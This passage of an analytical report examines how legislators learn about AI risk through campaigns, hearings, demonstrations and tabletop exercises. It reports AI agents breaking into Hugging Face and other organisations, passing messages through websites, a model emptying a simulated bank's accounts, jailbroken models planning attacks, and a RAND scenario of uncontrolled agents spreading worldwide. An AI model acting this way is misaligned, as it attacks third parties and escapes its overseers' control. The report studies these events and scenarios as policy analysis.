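| Campaign | What it wanted | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Rules for powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |

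ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 46 of its supporters were MPs, or roughly three a month, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. But the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a popular cause, and Friends of the Earth had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, compared with ControlAI's three. MPs also risked less by supporting the Big Ask, because they only had to sign a parliamentary motion.

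None of this shows whether a campaign informs anyone, because a campaign can recruit MPs quickly without improving their understanding. The assessment also covers the Conservative Environment Network, which recruits Conservative MPs who favour environmental protection, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, in which Conservative MPs opposed climate policies. The first had more than 130 MPs at its peak, and the second gathered about 50 signatories. Where the two groups disagreed about climate policy, at least one must have been recruiting MPs to a mistaken view.

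### Canada, Germany and the United States

By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the UK, Canada, Germany and the United States. The Canadian work depends on one man, a former safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group. Writing as Ishual (2026), he says in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he briefed over 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each between July 2025 and late November 2026, including more than 100 of Canada's roughly 335 MPs. Over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the Canadian statement.

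That is about 30 supporters for every 100 people briefed, a lower ratio than in the UK, but the Canadian statement is more demanding. Its supporters call for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with ways to verify that countries comply. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada lists Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the MPs of his party, the Bloc Québécois. If the 40 supporters include his colleagues, some of them may be following a party decision without being briefed.

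ControlAI also had one employee in Germany as of March 2026. In April, the German version of its *Campaign Statement* named one supporter, Matthias Mieves, and still said that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement. ControlAI seems to have copied its Canadian request with few changes, which makes its work in the two countries easier to compare but suggests that it did little to adapt the request to German politics.

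In the United States, lgonza and the co-author count briefings for 18 members of Congress and for staff at more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. Much of the audience was staff, who may study the subject for longer than the members they work for but can't vote on it. ControlAI asks lawmakers to support a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. By September 2026 it had also shared a draft bill with offices of both parties, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

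### What companies and sceptics tell ministers

ControlAI's access to backbenchers looks less impressive beside the industry's access to ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, using government disclosures and the lobbying register for late 2024 to the end of 2025. The UK's technology department held 314 of these, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across government.

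The authors warn that the comparison is not like-for-like, since ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers and peers, whose meetings with companies the government does not disclose. The disclosed figures also leave out informal contact. The authors say that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence. The count also doesn't show what was discussed, which could have been a company's request for a data centre or its warning about cyberattacks.

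ControlAI has published much of its pitch, but companies usually keep their briefings private. One exception is a meeting in April 2026 between Anthropic and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, the week after the company said its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release to the public. Solomon called Anthropic's decision to give the model to cyber defenders first "the responsible path" in a statement quoted in Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026). He may have thought so before the meeting, but a minister who learns about a danger from the company that created it is likely to hear the company's solution at the same time, and less likely to hear from critics of that solution.

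Solomon heard a sceptical view from industry in September, when he shared a conference panel in Montreal with Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Gomez called figures such as a 10% chance of extinction "extremely misleading", because they are gut feelings that look like measurements. He wanted policy to deal with current AI and what people can foresee in the near future. He also accused a few Silicon Valley companies of using safety to shut out competitors. That worry is reasonable, but Cohere is a smaller competitor and has an interest in raising it.

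When asked at the conference whether AI poses an existential risk, Solomon avoided a direct answer and said, "We take all the risks seriously." The same day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI developed by Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero. A count of public supporters would leave Solomon out, although this funding was a far greater commitment to AI safety than a signature.

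## Hearings, private sessions and official reports

Evan Solomon heard Anthropic's view of AI risk in April 2026 and Aidan Gomez's very different view in September. A legislature can hear both views in one afternoon, but only if whoever picks the speakers invites both sides. If the session is private, nobody outside the room can check what the speakers said.

### Who speaks, and what record remains

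Six sessions for US lawmakers and UN diplomats show how much the arrangements vary:

| Session | Speakers | Who chose them | Who could listen | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI Insight Forum, 6 December 2023 | Malo Bourgon, Hodan Omaar and others | Four senators, led by Chuck Schumer | Senators and the other speakers | Written statements |
| House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, 16 April 2026 | Executives, academics and policy experts | The subcommittee | Lawmakers and reporters | Remarks in the press |
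| Classified briefings, April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Each company sent its own people | Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee | A committee aide's short summary |
| Private briefing, 16 September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra | Senator Bernie Sanders | Members of Congress | What people told reporters afterwards |
| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue, Yoshua Bengio | France convened the meeting | Anyone | Public speeches |
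| Senate subcommittee hearing, 30 September 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The subcommittee, under Josh Hawley | Anyone | Video and written testimony |

A formal hearing leaves the best record. The committee's chair usually picks most of the witnesses, and the other party can usually add at least one. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Hawley's subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) provides the text and a recording, so in 2029 anyone can look up exactly what he predicted.

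In a private session, a senator can ask a basic question without an opponent using it in an advertisement, and a company can describe a security flaw without telling attackers about it. But a false claim is more likely to go unchallenged, because the people who could correct it never hear it.

### Opposing testimony in 2023

In 2023 Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". The one on 6 December was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

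Bourgon (2023), chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the senators an argument with four steps:

1. AI will probably soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks. When researchers automate a task such as chess, AI tends to overtake people quickly and stay ahead. He expected the same for science, persuasion and planning how to gain power.
2. Developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they want, because they "grow" models and don't understand how the results work.
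3. A more intelligent species can destroy others without hating them. People have driven many species extinct because human goals conflicted with the animals' interests.
4. So if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve the problem of its goals, the most likely outcome is human extinction.

Bourgon acknowledged that the AI of 2023 posed no existential threat and that nobody could forecast the timing well. The third step is the easiest to dispute, because people build AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, while the species that people wiped out had no such influence over people. Bourgon could reply that tests only help if they reveal how a system will behave once it is more powerful. He also told the senators that solving the problem might take generations. This was his institute's judgement, and they could not check it from a five-page statement.

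He asked for an office with the power to license the most advanced AI, and for an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. To enforce this, he wanted governments to explore confining the most advanced chips to a limited number of monitored data centres, with no exceptions for militaries.

In 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth popularised the phrase "God-like AI". Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, argued that such religious language polarises people and makes disaster seem inevitable. She compared the fear of AI to an earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought that stopping physics research because of that fear would have been a mistake.

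The fear about the collider shows that a frightening story can spread widely without being true. But physicists had strong evidence that the machine was safe, because cosmic rays with even more energy had been hitting the Earth for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable evidence that their systems are safe.

Omaar wrote that experts disagreed about the risk and that policymakers could not know which side was right. She did not tell the senators to ignore it, but proposed an institute modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The institute would define artificial general intelligence, design tests for it, and plan whom to alert if somebody built it. Bourgon wanted governments to step in before anyone built such a system. An alert afterwards would be enough if the first system is easy to contain, but too late if it can escape quickly.

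A senator who read both statements got the sceptical case from someone who believed it, which is one sign of an informative briefing. But in their statements, Bourgon and Omaar barely addressed each other's arguments. Bourgon did not call AI God-like, and Omaar did not answer Bourgon's argument that developers can't choose a model's goals. The senators may have asked them to respond to each other, but the Senate released no full record of the discussion.

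Schumer's working group produced a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Several AI bills then stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, arguing that without public hearings, the press and the public had little understanding of the need to act. Their explanation is hard to test, but Congress held public hearings on AI in 2025 and 2026 and still passed no law to regulate the most powerful models.

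### A roundtable and two classified briefings

By April 2026 some lawmakers were raising the subject of human extinction themselves. The Associated Press reports that Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked at the House Oversight roundtable whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". It reports very different fears from other members. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and John McGuire worried that an AI model might reach a "moral" conclusion and stop US forces from taking lethal action.

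Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. The roundtable covered so many subjects, from pornographic deepfakes to factory automation, that Crane can't have had much time to examine either point.

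Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws quickly, and OpenAI was releasing a similar model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the briefings covered the models' implications for the security of critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI. OpenAI said it had also briefed other committees and the White House that week.

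The company that built an unreleased model knows the most about it, so the staff needed to hear from the companies. But the staff could not discuss classified details with an outside expert who lacked clearance. If a company exaggerated its model's abilities or left out a failure in its security, the staff would have had trouble finding out. Members of the committee spoke publicly of fear after watching a demonstration at a different session that month.

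### Sanders's briefing and the Security Council

Sanders invited all senators to his briefing with a letter about "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). He thus stated a conclusion before anyone had spoken. The announced speakers included Hinton, who has warned about AI since 2023; Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same danger; and Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody from the large AI companies was due to speak. The announced list also included no prominent sceptic.

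The briefing was officially bipartisan, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who took part, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), which cites NBC News. It was not a formal hearing, so it produced no minutes or sworn testimony. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said afterwards that this was the last moment to get meaningful control of AI agents. Senators who already agreed with Sanders had more reason to attend, so their reactions are weak evidence that the speakers changed anyone's mind.

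When reporters asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he based this on researchers' forecasts that superintelligence is only a few years away, and on AI already helping to design better AI. Cotra could instead describe what hundreds of agents had done, and a senator could accept her findings without accepting Hinton's forecast.

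A week later, the Security Council heard from the companies. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI", though he warned against "doomerism" and said OpenAI would follow a middle path. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He asked for an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

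The speakers did not all support one another. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from their own choices. Delangue, who co-founded Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models were more restricted. His account is an argument against some of the restrictions a frightened government might impose.

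The governments heard the same speeches but reached different conclusions. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework to regulate AI, China wanted stronger rules and emergency procedures, and Britain said companies could not be left to protect the public. The United States opposed a global regulator. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* notes that the Council also discussed AI in 2023, when China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and in 2024, when the US secretary of state chaired the meeting. Countries seem to have held most of their positions before hearing the speeches.

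### The International AI Safety Report and other written evidence

Governments also get warnings in writing. The most ambitious example is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the UK's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. More than 30 countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They summarise published research and don't recommend policies.

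Omaar was sceptical of plans for such a body, which people often compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate scientists understand the mechanism of global warming well, whereas research on AI safety is young. She reported critics' warnings that a panel might find only "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment" and that its findings could become political.

The International AI Safety Report partly avoids the first problem by describing disagreements instead of settling them. For instance, the first full edition, from January 2025, explained that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. A minister who reads this learns that experts disagree and what the main positions are.

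The minister doesn't learn how many experts hold each position, though. A view that 5% of researchers share can take up as many words as one that 60% share. Adding survey results would help. A yearly report is also too slow to keep up, so Bengio and his colleagues began publishing shorter updates in 2025.

Some official reports add new evidence. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, whether people could misuse common chatbots. Its investigators got four chatbots to produce plans for attacks, each within 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The investigators also wrote that the details were not new and that many were already on the internet, and they included the companies' responses. Legislators can therefore see both the finding and the main reasons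 to doubt its importance. However, the finding concerns misuse and has little bearing on whether people could lose control of AI.

Other evidence has become harder to get. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the US government's centre for testing AI has stopped publishing its research. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing powerful models in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still asking in October how much the industry had influenced it. A senator may not know how the government tests AI because officials have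 kept that information private, a problem technical training would not solve.

### What alarmed Congress in September

Within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Many other events that summer could also have contributed to the alarm. The dates below come from the companies' disclosures, Curi, Stan, The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* and The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

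| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government website (disclosed on 23 September) |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (disclosed later that month) |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and posts his warning |
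| 9 September | Lawmakers announce proposals; Sanders invites senators to a briefing |
| Same week | Six research groups say OpenAI's agents used at least ten more websites to pass messages |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on companies to slow down; Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| 14 September | Congress returns from recess; Schumer demands a classified briefing |
| 16 September | Sanders's briefing takes place |
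| 23 September | Altman and Amodei address the Security Council |

Sanders's briefing, the Security Council meeting and Amodei's essay all came after the first wave of proposals, so they can't have started the alarm, though they may have kept it going.

The attack on Hugging Face had been public for more than seven weeks without producing a similar wave, which suggests that Coxon made a difference. But earlier warnings from insiders such as Hinton and Kokotajlo had not produced one either. Coxon's warning may have worked because the hacks had already made it believable, in which case Congress needed both a frightening event and someone to explain what it might lead to.

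Observers at the time offered other explanations. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, who thought most politicians were hearing from an actual researcher for the first time. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Coordination could explain why his post spread so quickly, but it would not show whether lawmakers were right to believe it.

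An election was also less than two months away. In an Associated Press poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A representative could have called for action because voters were worried, without ever having thought about loss of control, or could have worried about it for years and seen a good time to say so.

In September, some members became more outspoken about views they already largely held. Ted Lieu had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, Crane had asked his question in April, and Sanders already supported a pause. If the "dozens" who expressed alarm numbered 50, more than 90% of the 535 members of Congress had not joined them.

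To isolate a cause, researchers would have needed to ask a sample of members the same questions about AI in June, August and September. They could then have seen whether estimates rose after the hacks, after Coxon's post, or not at all.

### Leaders who heard the warnings and disagreed

President Trump responded on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. At the UN he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said he would not stifle something that "will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Sanders says Trump takes this position because he understands very little about the issue and cares mainly about the economic cost of slowing down, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'li Senatör Sanders'dan kontrolsüz süper yapay zekaya karşı uyarı*.

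This applies the claim about non-specialist leaders to the most powerful of them, and Trump's words support only part of it. He clearly cares about the economic cost. But he expects AI to outdo the Industrial Revolution, so he is not underestimating what it can do. He has also said he favours kill switches, and he has commissioned his science advisers to report on AI's risks. He may think the danger is small, or that losing the race to China would be worse.

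Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave the second reason explicitly. He said that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China, "and that is a threat to every single American". He wanted lawmakers to handle AI as they had earlier technologies and to meet top AI executives. He called the relationship he wanted with the companies a "partnership" (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Johnson's argument is strongest if whoever builds AI keeps control of it. Winning the race is less of an advantage if people might lose control of AI altogether. Sanders compares the situation to the nuclear treaties between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

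Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-written tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that he expected market competition, industry cooperation and open communication with the government to deal with the risks. Michael runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, so he has much more contact with advanced technology than most leaders. He also had a reason to distrust warnings from Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael was moving the Pentagon's classified work to other companies.

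Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Many people who warn about AI would agree. But Kratsios concluded that each country should build its own expertise, not that governments should create a global regulator.

A senior Democrat on a House committee shared the Republicans' scepticism. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and said that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. They admitted that Congress needs to understand AI better, but thought it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn about it when a special committee could do so. This is probably the clearest case of a leader rejecting the warning without having studied it, though a rule of thumb about extreme predictions will often be right.

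Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is harder to classify. He had asked about automated AI research in 2025, and he introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu. After Coxon's warning, he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for careful policymaking. He seems to have understood the danger well enough to legislate against it, but he still didn't want Congress to rush.

### October to December

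Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models, keeps technology from China, and is preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). By early December, no public report had confirmed that the briefing took place, though it could have happened in secret.

NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that the party's senators chose Schumer as the next majority leader on 1 December. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, so many may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than human extinction.

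The alarm had still not produced agreement on what to do. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, but finds no consensus on which could become law. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special Senate committee on AI, while Cruz, who chairs one of the existing committees, says taking the subject away from them "makes no sense".

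Hickok and Rotenberg want Schumer to hold public hearings this time, with workers, teachers and independent scientists as well as executives. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans a public hearing in January on AI's risks.

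## Live demonstrations and tabletop exercises

In a live demonstration, legislators watch what a model can do, sometimes in answer to their own questions, rather than hear a witness describe it. In a tabletop exercise, they role-play an invented crisis and have to decide how to respond, usually with too little time and information. If leaders underestimate AI because they have never seen what it can do, both formats should change their minds more than a talk does.

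Both formats also give the organiser more influence over what leaders conclude. A speaker who claims that AI could take over a country's water and power systems has to give reasons, but the organiser of an exercise can simply announce that it has happened.

### Models without safeguards

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all members of the House to a closed session on "jailbroken" AI, meaning models that no longer have their built-in safeguards. Researchers and students from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave the demonstration, according to Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*. Members could question several American and foreign models, whose names the presenters concealed. The researchers also described asking two models to plan an attack, which the model with safeguards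 refused to do and the other did. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said a model had answered one of his questions in under three seconds, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the counterterrorism subcommittee, spoke to reporters afterwards and called what he had just seen "very scary". He said AI needed guardrails and that Congress should work with companies to keep children safe. Other members told Axios that the session had given them new urgency about regulating AI, and Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

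Five months later Pfluger introduced a bill to create prize competitions for making AI more transparent and harder to attack, as San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026) reports. The demonstration may have made the danger feel more immediate to him, but he was already worried about AI and legislating on it. MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* quotes a letter dated 17 March, five weeks before the session, in which he calls extremists' use of AI "a broad and evolving national security threat." The House had passed an earlier bill of his on terrorists' use of AI the previous November.

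Comparing the two models was a fair way to show that safeguards affect a model's answers. It did not show whether the plans would have worked, or how much they added to what an attacker could find online.

The session was also entirely about misuse, so a member could leave very alarmed without having learned anything about loss of control.

### When a company gives the demonstration

Anthropic also gave the committee a live demonstration of its Mythos model. Garbarino said that its staff told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and it did. The bank was presumably simulated. The model could also repair the weakness it found.

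Garbarino concluded that the government urgently needs models like Mythos to defend its own systems. He wanted testing and guardrails, but said "I don't think we should slow down" in remarks the committee released through EIN Presswire. He seems to have become both more worried about AI and more eager to use it. He may be right that defenders need these models, but this conclusion also suits a company that sells one. Someone from ControlAI could have shown the same attack on the same bank and then asked for a ban on superintelligence.

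Non-profits have their own reasons for choosing what to show. CivAI, a Californian non-profit, demonstrates things like deepfakes and personalised scams to officials. It has no model to sell, but it aims to make people aware of AI's dangers, so it has little reason to show an AI agent getting stuck on a simple form.

Any demonstration would be more informative if members chose some of the tasks and presenters reported how often the model failed. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the audience sees only that attempt, they will learn what it can do but greatly overestimate how reliably it does it.

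### An attack with no known author

RAND, an American research organisation, has run one of the best-documented exercises on loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions, starting in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and required no preparation.

The players take the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each represents the interests of one department but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting, while notetakers record the discussion.

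The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players on an enormous cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and other countries report similar attacks. The organisers know who is responsible, but they don't tell the players. The players can question the expert before they discuss what to recommend to the president.

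The second turn is set a week later. The organisers reveal that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players must advise the president again. Afterwards, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their original advice, and in some sessions also asks what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

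Withholding the attacker's identity presents the players with a dilemma. If China was responsible, they thought the attack would be an act of war and the United States should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would be very hard. A lecturer could explain this in a minute, but players may remember it better if they recommend confronting China and then learn that the United States needed its help.

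The players also looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker quickly and to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them.

Many players said it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. But the organisers had decided how far it would spread, and Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large. The players' pessimism is therefore evidence about what officials could do in that scenario, but it doesn't show how likely the scenario is.

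### Who plays, and what recurs

RAND has used the same format, which it calls "Day After", for other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise about a pandemic that begins with an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, on a version for European governments, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

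| Exercise | Sessions | People | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | Uncontrolled AI agents carry out a global cyberattack |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident, and others race to acquire similar weapons |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 in each | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then an equally capable model appears with few safeguards |

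By Smith and colleagues' count, only 17 of the 50 players in the first group were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 attended the same session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND invited officials whose offices worked on AI or national security, and others who had shown an interest in AI or whom earlier invitees had recommended. These officials probably knew more about AI than most.

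The players in the European exercises were all senior officials, from Germany, the Netherlands and France. They played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly funded the company that made the dangerous model, so acting against the company meant admitting their own mistake. In all three countries, the players argued about when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. They also found that they depended on the company's account of how dangerous its model was. This lesson is more specific than "AI is dangerous", and a government can act on it by hiring people who can test models independently.

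Players in the American pandemic exercise also asked for practical measures, above all better surveillance to detect outbreaks early. They disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes the threat from biological weapons or only makes existing attackers more effective, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

*Intelligence Rising* gives players more control over the story. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to help decision-makers test their assumptions, according to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Usually, four teams take the roles of governments and AI companies for four to five hours. They negotiate, develop technology and act against one another, and the organiser decides the results.

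The companies usually end up in a race, and often assure governments that safety is important while giving it a low priority themselves. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Leaders could learn from these patterns how people behave under competition. But in one version of the rules, a team wins by staying three points ahead of its rivals in military power, influence, cyber power or money, so players who have read those rules may race in order to win the game.

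Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Facilitators could notice patterns that no single player would see, but they might also remember best the games that fitted their expectations.

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one person plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which his AI became more capable. He notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A human player could therefore make the AI look too easy to beat, although an organiser who lets every clever plan succeed could make it look unbeatable.

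Adler's title suggests the game influenced him, but he had worked on AI safety for years and may not respond as a minister would. None of the organisers appears to have published a comparison of players' beliefs before and after a game. RAND's notetakers recorded what players wanted the government to prepare, which was the purpose of the exercise, so nobody knows whether the players left thinking loss of control was more likely.

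### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other organisations ran Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself, and James Woolsey played the director of the CIA, a post he had once held.

Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby describe the exercise in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). It began with about two dozen cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City. Over three meetings, which covered two weeks in the game, the players had to decide who should get a limited supply of 12 million vaccine doses. By the end, 16,000 people in 25 states had caught smallpox and 1,000 had died. The players also saw a forecast of three million cases if the outbreak wasn't controlled.

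A month later, Nunn told a House committee that the country's lack of preparation was a real emergency. By the end of 2001, the government had ordered more than 150 million additional doses of vaccine.

The exercise can't fully explain this order. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn would have been strong reasons to buy vaccine anyway, and the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000. Nunn was also worried about such attacks before he played the president. In January 2001 he had co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks.

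Critics, including the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg, objected to the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. In a model that Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in 2001, each person infected three. Dark Winter's attackers infected 3,000 people, so the third round of spread from them would produce three million new cases if each person infected ten others, but only 81,000 if each infected three. The designers defended their figure by pointing to past outbreaks in Europe, some of which had spread very fast in winter.

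Players could learn from either number that the country had too little vaccine, since 12 million doses were far too few for everyone who would demand one, but their estimate of how bad an attack would be could have been wrong by a factor of 37. Officials also had to weigh the risk of the vaccine itself. When the government tried to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 2003, only about 40,000 took part, partly because of the side effects. The absence of a smallpox attack since then doesn't show that the preparations were a mistake.

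### Why a detailed story seems likely

Tabletop exercises need detailed scenarios, because participants can't make decisions about "a catastrophe" in general. But detail can make an event seem more likely than it is.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked some analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

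The analysts who heard the longer story should have given the lower estimate. Relations could break down without an invasion of Poland, so a breakdown with an invasion can't be more likely than a breakdown of any kind. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people often judge how likely a story is by how well its parts fit together, or by how easily they can imagine it happening. The invasion made the breakdown easier to believe because it gave the two countries a reason to fall out.

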